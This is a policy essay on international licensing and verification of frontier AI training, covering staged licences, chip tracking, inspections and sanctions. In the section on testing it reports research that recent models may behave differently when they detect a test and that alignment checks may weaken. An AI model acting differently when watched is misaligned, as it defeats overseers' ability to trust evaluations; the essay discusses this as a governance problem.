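| Stage | What Fennmark submits | What the authority can do |
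|---|---|---|
| Before training | Estimate of compute, security plan, test results from its previous model | Refuse the run or limit its size |
| During training | Test results at agreed points | Pause the run |
| Before use inside the company | Tests of the finished model and a plan for monitoring it | Keep the model isolated |
| Before release to customers | Results from outside testers and safeguards against misuse | Delay the release or limit access |
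| Before release of the weights | Evidence that the model is safe even if users remove its safeguards | Refuse |

Permission for internal use is especially important if companies use each model to build the next. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that the company decides which work is exempt as safety research. A licensing authority could decide that instead, though it would need staff who understood the research.

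Staged licences also have drawbacks. If the authority paused the run in May, Fennmark might still have to pay for thousands of idle chips. Investors would be reluctant to finance a run without knowing which results would stop it, so the authority would have to publish its criteria before training began. Officials might also hesitate to refuse a finished model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A refused model would still be on Fennmark's servers, so the first licence should require good security even if the planned model seems harmless.

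### What the tests can establish

Much of an application would consist of test results, which can show that a model is able to do something but are weaker evidence that it is not. If evaluators fail to get a model to break into a secure network, a more skilled or patient team might still succeed. Finke describes an exercise in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

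Measurements can also be too imprecise for a threshold. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, with length defined as the time a human programmer would take. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit was difficult to find because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. If a licence were mandatory above 24 hours, METR could not have determined from this result whether the model needed one.

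Another problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models do this and that access to their weights and training records does not solve the problem. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the result.

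A regulator could therefore rely on tests more safely when refusing a licence than when granting one. Before granting one, it should also ask for evidence of safeguards that do not depend on the model's good behaviour, such as strong security, limits on what the model can access, and a monitoring system that outsiders have tried to defeat.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, according to Rost, but none that used generative AI. Most of the authorised devices do one narrow job, and reviewers can assess how well they do it. The FDA also lets manufacturers include a plan for future changes in their application. A similar plan could spare Fennmark a new application for every minor update, if the authority set clear limits on what counted as minor.

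### Who decides, and how quickly

Technical staff could examine the evidence and an independent group of experts could recommend a decision, but states would probably want the final say on a refusal. The outcome could then depend on the voting rule. If the experts recommended a licence for Fennmark and a council of 15 states voted eight in favour and five against, with two abstentions, the licence would be approved under a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule.

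| Voting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Consensus | No licence |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | No licence, because 8 of 13 is only 62% |
| Simple majority of votes cast | Licence |
| Approval unless two-thirds vote to reject | Licence |

The last rule resembles the Seabed Authority's and suits an organisation that wants to encourage an industry. States can reconsider a refusal to license a frontier AI model, but they may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous one, so it seems more sensible to require a two-thirds vote to grant a licence and fewer votes to suspend one. Five rivals could then block Fennmark for commercial reasons. The authority could reduce this risk by requiring every refusal to cite a published criterion and by letting the company appeal. If national regulators decided on applications, as they do in aviation, the council would vote only on thresholds and standards, and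 governments would have fewer chances to obstruct one another's companies.

States would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Under a licence, Fennmark must show that its plan is acceptable. A draft American bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 puts the burden on the government. According to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News, an evaluator who found an imminent threat would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The threat would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Putting the burden on the government would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a regulator that was unsure about a model would have to let it go ahead.

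The length of the procedure is easier to settle. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which American developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. If a review took 46 days, as in the Security Council's channel for Iran, Fennmark would have to apply by 14 January to start on 1 March. If it took 90 days, Fennmark would have to apply by 1 December. Such delays are tolerable for a project that takes months to prepare, provided the deadline is firm and everyone knows what happens if the authority misses it.

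The American framework lacks that certainty. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the White House for keeping it secret and asks for public thresholds, fixed deadlines and clear outcomes, but accepts that the government needs to keep some tests confidential. Export controls have combined public thresholds with secret assessment methods for decades. Companies can look up which strength of encryption needs approval, while officials keep the way they assess it classified. An international authority could do the same, and developers would find it harder to train their models to pass secret tests.

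### Protecting trade secrets

Fennmark's application would contain information that competitors would want, such as its training methods. The EU AI Act requires regulators to keep trade secrets confidential, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. An international body would find it harder to reassure companies, because its inspectors might come from a rival developer's country. The body could require inspectors to examine the most sensitive material only on the company's own premises and computers, and to send the council their conclusions without the underlying data.

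But other people could not then fully check the conclusions. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff to study how quickly the company was developing AI. METR concluded that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report because it was commercially sensitive and might help others to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. States voting on Fennmark's licence would be unlikely to accept a summary without its main evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to let a small group of reviewers from several countries read the full file under a duty of secrecy.

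### When to relax the limits

If an agreement banned training runs above a certain size, states would eventually need a way to decide that larger ones were safe. Finke looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of them sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

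He judges possible conditions by four criteria. He considers accuracy the most important, meaning that a condition reflects whether the risks have really fallen. Next is how much sovereignty states keep, then verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell when the condition has been met. The last is precedent, or whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
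|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations make enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The most accurate condition would be that the chance of catastrophe had fallen far enough, but this is hard to define. States could ask a council of experts to judge whether this condition had been met, but governments might disagree with the council's answer and resent being bound by it. States could instead ask the council to answer narrower questions, such as whether researchers can completely explain a capable model's outputs. Relying on an absence of incidents would be simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the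 limits could cause an incident on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that address AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree to these conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed themselves to research on the ozone layer before they knew what measures to take. That convention set no binding limits on emissions, whereas Finke's agreement would restrict training from the start.

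A fixed compute limit would become less effective over five years as training became more efficient. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, a training run at the limit at the end of that period would be equivalent to one using 100,000 times as much compute at the start. If it rose threefold a year, the factor would be 243. The organisation would need the power to lower the limit during the five years, or the danger the agreement was meant to prevent might arrive before the agreement expired.

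A state could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice at once would be free to resume larger runs by the time the outsider was ready. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

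## Checking that nobody trains without permission

If the licensing authority turned Fennmark down and the company started its training run anyway, other states would need to find out, preferably before Fennmark finished the model. They would also want to know in advance that they could detect such a run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that a state may be unwilling to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same.

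Most verification plans focus on AI chips and the buildings that house them. Training data and code are so compact that a search would rarely find them, and electricity has too many other uses. But a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which depend on a few suppliers. ASML makes the machines used to produce the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce that memory. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory, and that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today or, probably, in the next few years.

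### How large a site inspectors must find

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of full speed. A site with 10,000 of them would then perform:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second

At 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 chips it would take about 290 days.

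| Chips | Approximate power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

If the licensing threshold were 10^25 FLOP, inspectors who could find only sites with 10,000 chips would miss a developer who crossed it slowly with 1,000. Companies rarely train so slowly now because rivals would overtake them, but a slow secret run would be more attractive if an agreement held those rivals back. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which even 100 chips could exceed within a year.

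### Finding the chips

Like MIRI's draft treaty, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes a global register that would track chips from production to the customer. States could start registering new chips fairly quickly because so few factories make them. But a register lists only where chips should be, so someone has to check that they are there.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Shipping documents are the easiest to examine, but smugglers can forge them. The United States could also pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had moved the chips to another country would struggle to comply. The disruption would be small, since one American computing centre already replaces about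 nine in every 2,000 such chips a year. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls, and it would first need a register of chips.

Chips can also help to prove where they are. A server at a known location sends a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, or show what a chip is computing. A capable adversary might also interfere with the signals or take over a server.

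The American chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but on 30 November it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch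 AI has counted worldwide. The tool does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*).

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would require some means of checking exported chips within a year, but let the Commerce Department choose between location signals, audits and other methods. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. The criticism is fair, because a company that knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them.

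The bill would help officials locate diverted chips but not disable them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year. Anyone running advanced chips would need a licence, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The hardware itself would therefore enforce the licence, though the licence would cover the use of a chip and not a particular training run.

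A register would have to detect smuggled shipments of widely varying sizes. Erich Grunewald said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that illegal shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. One of the largest could support a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. Servers with advanced Nvidia chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and in November 2026 their Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, over alleged chip smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws.

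An international register could not simply adopt Nvidia's system, because China would probably insist on one that its own engineers had examined. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a way into secure computers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denies it.

#### Declared sites and hidden ones

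States could also declare their large data centres, as they declare nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Inspectors would then know where to go and how many chips to expect. Declaring sites requires no new technology, but a state could leave one out. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine the designs of new data centres and visit during construction to check for hidden rooms. Governments might worry that a list of sites would help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

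Satellites can search for undeclared sites without the host country's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

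Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and chemical plants, and inspectors would need the cooperation of the local electricity company. Both methods are ready for finding large sites, but they are much less useful for sites with 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 290 days. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that others could not rule out that a state was hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Its estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

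### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know about a site, they can visit it, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone removes them. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that states could start doing this immediately. Avellar and Grunewald rate physical visits as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. Video inspections are cheaper, but a company could use AI to fake the footage.

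Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that had the right labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore test that the equipment works and check the identity of whoever shows them round.

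Inspectors can count the chips accurately and still not know what they are computing. Suppose Fennmark says that its 10,000 chips only answer customers' questions. Over a year, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Inspectors would compare this total with the work that Fennmark declared, and re-run random samples of that work to check the results. If they could account for 95% of the capacity, the other 5% would still be about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, though too little for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Two such sites would together have more than 10^25 operations of unexplained capacity.

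Fennmark would not want foreign inspectors to take its models away. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors re-run the samples on a separate group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, and Fennmark would control what information left the room.

#### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to work out how states could combine such checks. They reduce the problem to four questions: whether the declared work took place, whether it followed the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether anyone has hidden chips. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions, so another layer might still catch a cheat who got past one.

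| Layer | What it would use | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data that each chip runs | Skilled attackers can often break such features | Needs substantial research |
| Network taps | Devices that record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs substantial research |
| Physical sensors | Measurements of power use and other signals, compared with the declared work | Measurements are imprecise | Needs substantial research |
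| Whistleblowers | Confidential reports from staff | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors' questions to staff | Staff may lie convincingly | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the evidence | Usable with little preparation |

They give no dates for the first three layers, but judge that a determined state could probably get round these layers until researchers make substantial progress. Features built into chips would reveal the most about what the chips were doing. Some chips already have features that let two parties run a test without seeing each other's secrets, and the UK AI Security Institute has used these features in a pilot with Anthropic. But the chip would be reporting on its own work, and its owner might be trying to deceive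 the inspectors. If a hardware flaw made the reports unreliable, states might have to replace the chips, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because states could design them for security and fit them to existing chips. Precise monitoring might require one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. In one version, each chip would sit in a case with a secure processor that checks its activity, and the case would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one form of this in less than two years.

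A cheaper approach, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes, is to monitor a whole cluster of chips at its connection to the outside world. Inspectors would still have to analyse the recordings to work out what the cluster had done, and the method does not address undeclared sites.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how quickly data can move in and out of small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry answers to customers but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to Fennmark's code. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow such limits. If inspectors still could not be sure what chips were doing,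 the treaty would require the owner to switch them off and inspectors to confirm that they stayed off.

#### What staff and spies can reveal

Unauthorised training is harder to hide when many people know about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose regular meetings between inspectors and staff, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. These measures need no new hardware, and staff might also expose attempts to deceive cameras or sensors.

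Nobody knows how reliable whistleblowers would be. A government could choose a small team of loyal people and watch them closely. Developers will also need fewer engineers as AI takes over more of the engineering, although people will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Smaller countries would have to rely on larger ones for this intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that a third country might trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States, because each would want to catch the other. This seems reasonable if only one of them cheats, but it would not protect smaller countries if both ignored the rules.

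#### How soon a system could start

Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but they think states could verify many agreements soon because physical access can often make up for missing technology. An early agreement would therefore have to be more intrusive, with more inspectors in more buildings. States that wanted a less intrusive system would have to fund the research first and accept the delay.

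Avellar and Grunewald argue that an imperfect check is worthwhile if it makes evasion sufficiently costly. That standard works well for smuggling, where each intercepted shipment reduces the total, but it is less reassuring for frontier training, where one successful violation could produce a dangerous model.

### Cases that are harder to check

A developer might spread one training run over several data centres. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each site has 5,000 chips and would not look capable of a very large run on its own. They therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings. Inspectors could count all the chips one developer controls, visit smaller sites and limit the connections between them. If training became practical on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, tracking AI chips would no longer be enough. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers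 could still help, because such a project would probably need many accomplices.

Better algorithms cause a more lasting problem. If they improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, then in two years a hundred chips could take 29 days to train the equivalent of a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today. Inspectors would then have to look for sites the size of a shipping container. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for hidden sites will fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could permanently prevent a given ability from spreading. They think verification should cover the most advanced models, so that governments have time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others can build such models.

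Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips already in circulation to the companies that own them. Inspectors could probably trace much of the rest, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as in the 10,000-chip example. One owner is unlikely to have them all. States could declare their existing chips when they joined an agreement, and inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records and reward people who reported hidden stocks. If all new chips went straight into the register, the hidden stock could not grow.

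Governments might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Limits on the connections between chips could help, since an army could show that its chips were unable to work together to train a large model, without revealing what it used them for. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the computer rooms, or use a guarded computer that reported only whether the site had passed. In nuclear arms control, the host country's staff accompany foreign inspectors throughout their visits. If a state rejected all of these measures, other states would have only satellites and intelligence, and could not be confident that it was keeping to the limits.

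Checks on training also miss stolen models. The proposed remedy is to keep a model's weights inside a well-secured data centre and monitor that site closely.

Distillation is harder to prevent because the copier may need only ordinary access to the model's answers. The copier still has to train a new model, but may use too little compute to need a licence. An authority could require Fennmark to identify its large customers and watch for anyone collecting answers in bulk. It could also extend the rules to smaller models based on tests of their abilities. Fennmark could not watch for distillation if it had released the model's weights.

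## Enforcing a refusal and dealing with states outside the system

Suppose the authority refuses Fennmark a licence for its run of 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors discover that the company has started anyway. Marovia, which hosts the data centre, belongs to the treaty and ought to switch off the chips, but its government does nothing. The authority has no police, so it can only publish its findings, suspend Marovia's vote and ask other members to act. Any serious penalty has to come from their governments.

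They would have to move quickly. With 100,000 chips, Fennmark would finish the run in about 29 days. Even the snapback procedure for Iran, which avoided the veto, could take 65 days in all. A penalty imposed after the run can punish Fennmark but comes too late to stop it from training the model, so penalties are useful mainly if they deter the violation.

### The violator's sum

A government thinking of breaking the rules can compare what it might gain with what it might lose. Let G be its gain if nobody detects the violation in time, L its loss if somebody does, and p the chance of detection. Cheating is then worth (1 − p) × G − p × L, and complying is worth zero. Compliance pays when

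p > G / (G + L)

Suppose the penalty, L, is 40, perhaps in billions of dollars of lost trade. If the gain from violating is 10, a state does better by complying once the chance of detection exceeds 10/50, or 20%. If the gain is 160, the chance has to exceed 160/200, or 80%. Other states would have to raise the penalty from 40 to 640 to lower that threshold to 20%.

Ordinary penalties deter a government less when it believes that AI will bring decisive power. It will value that power far above anything it could lose in trade, and may expect the finished model to protect it from punishment. If it also thinks a rival is cheating, cheating will look even better, because complying would mean falling behind.

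The calculation changes if the government believes that advanced AI endangers everyone, including itself. Suppose a successful violation is worth 160 but carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would cost the violator 1,000. The expected gain falls to 0.9 × 160 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 44, and a 52% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the risk is 15%, the expected gain is negative, and the government should comply even if there is no chance of detection.

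However, a violator acts on its own estimate of the risk, and a government that trusts its engineers may put it close to zero. Restraint also removes only the risk that a country would create itself. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), warns that leaders might accept a risk of ruin rather than lose to a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that if the leading country fails to align its AI, the follower suffers the ruin too. A government that expects others to take that risk anyway may therefore see little benefit in holding back.

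Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a pause between two countries. If one breaks the pause, the penalty is that the other resumes development too. In Gan's example, which uses illustrative values, a country that secretly advances gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if the other country finds out in time. A 32% chance of detection is just enough to deter it, but a country that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. States that fear a single dangerous model would want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires.

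The time to respond to cheating also shrinks as a pause goes on, because countries keep adding chips. In Gan's model, a trailing country that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that starts two years later needs less than six. Inspectors must then detect cheating about twice as fast, which costs more. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to nearly 32 months, while doubling the growth rate of compute cuts it to 11. A treaty that limited new chips as well as training runs should therefore remain enforceable for longer.

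### What sanctions have achieved

If Marovia ignored the authority, members could refer the case to the Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions. The Council has ordered such sanctions against North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes.

North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though according to Finke the UN does not recognise the withdrawal. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions that year and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. The sanctions now bar other countries from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory, and required those countries to send existing workers home by 2019. In a statement reproduced in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), eleven governments estimate that between 35,600 and 101,280 North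 Korean labourers are still abroad, nearly all in China and Russia. They estimate that the workers earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and say the money helped to pay for weapons.

The eleven governments do this monitoring themselves because a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the mandate of the UN's expert panel. Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026) reported that North Korea accused them of fabricating their findings. In October 2026 North Korea's foreign ministry said that sanctions would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

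Sanctions worked better with Iran, where the prospect of relief helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. Enforcement has been difficult since the sanctions returned in September 2025. Russia and China deny that the sanctions are valid, and in March 2026 the United States was still asking them to allow the appointment of a chair for the committee that oversees the sanctions (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council again (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The same month, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the expert panel on Iran, whose members the Council had never approved (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

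The snapback procedure prevented a veto from keeping the sanctions lifted, but a veto could still stop the experts from checking whether countries were applying them. States that copied the procedure for AI should also make the monitors' mandate renew automatically.

Sanctions made both programmes more expensive, and might well change the mind of a trading country such as Marovia. But they take years to work and depend on the cooperation of the target's neighbours and allies. North Korea kept its weapons because it was willing to be poor and could still trade with China and Russia.

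### Trade limits and blacklists

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members and later had to stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside would therefore lose both suppliers and customers. Developing countries that joined could get help from a fund to cover the cost of switching to substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply.

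The Montreal Protocol had the advantage that manufacturers could develop substitutes for the controlled chemicals at a reasonable cost, whereas frontier models have no obvious substitute. The Protocol's members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a controlled solvent, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Most products of AI are similarly made with AI but do not contain it, so trade limits would be easier to apply to chips and to direct access to models than to everything that companies make with AI.

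Blacklisting works without a treaty or a Security Council vote. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members review one another's laws and supervision. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses and a blacklist of the worst cases. Banks look more closely at business with listed countries, and members can take stronger measures against those on the blacklist. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI considers the Task Force a useful template because its reviews are flexible and non-compliance damages a country's reputation.

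Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and left it in 2022 after completing 34 required reforms. Iran and North Korea, which already had little access to foreign banks, have stayed on the blacklist for years. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine asked it to. The Task Force's pressure has worked best on countries that depend on foreign finance and have no powerful allies among its members.

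An AI version of the Task Force could list Marovia as a country that tolerates unlicensed training. Cloud companies, insurers and investors might then avoid its data centres, even if governments could not agree on sanctions. But banks act on the Task Force's lists partly because regulators can punish them if they do not, so cloud companies would need the same legal duty to check their customers.

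### Denying chips

States could also refuse to supply the hardware. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule meant to close this gap.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send covered chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips could perform 10^24 operations in 38 days but would need more than a year for 10^25.

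The rule extends licensing to cover sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which officials had already said they would not enforce. It can also apply to chips that a data centre already has, if the centre starts renting them to a restricted customer. The department will decide on applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

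Smugglers have evaded the controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its members allegedly relabelled chips with an invented brand and helped stage inspections, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). At about $30,000 each, that would be some 5,300 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in less than two months.

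A supplier may also relax the controls for reasons unrelated to safety. On the day of that announcement, President Trump signalled that approved customers in China could buy the H200, one of the smuggled models. In November 2026 he suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the chip customer Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported. An international authority could not depend on one country's controls to enforce its refusals. The treaty would have to oblige all the main suppliers to stop deliveries to any violator the authority identified, even an ally.

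Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers but have not stopped them. Finke cites an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and nobody knows how large the gap would be without controls. Denying chips would also affect only Fennmark's next run, since the chips for this one are already in Marovia.

### Chips that need several states' approval

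A more powerful version would let states shut down chips they have already sold. Finke describes proposals in which the parties to an agreement hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Al Ramiah and colleagues include a related mechanism, offline licensing, in their plan for a global pause.

Suppose five governments each hold a secret digital key. Every new chip would run only with a permit signed by the required governments. Each permit would cover a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until it received a new one. If the authority refused Fennmark a licence, the governments would not renew its permits, and the run would end without Marovia's help.

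This could deter a violator when ordinary penalties would not. If the gain from a violation were 1,000 and the penalty 40, complying would be the better choice only if the chance of being caught and stopped exceeded 96%. Inspectors could hardly guarantee that, but a reliable lock might make it possible.

If all five governments had to sign, any one of them could shut down another's data centres during an unrelated dispute, including those that served hospitals and banks. If three signatures were enough, an alliance of three could approve its own runs and block everyone else's. A government that lost its computing power during a military crisis might treat the loss as an attack. States might also hoard unlocked chips or build their own, and intelligence agencies would try to steal the keys.

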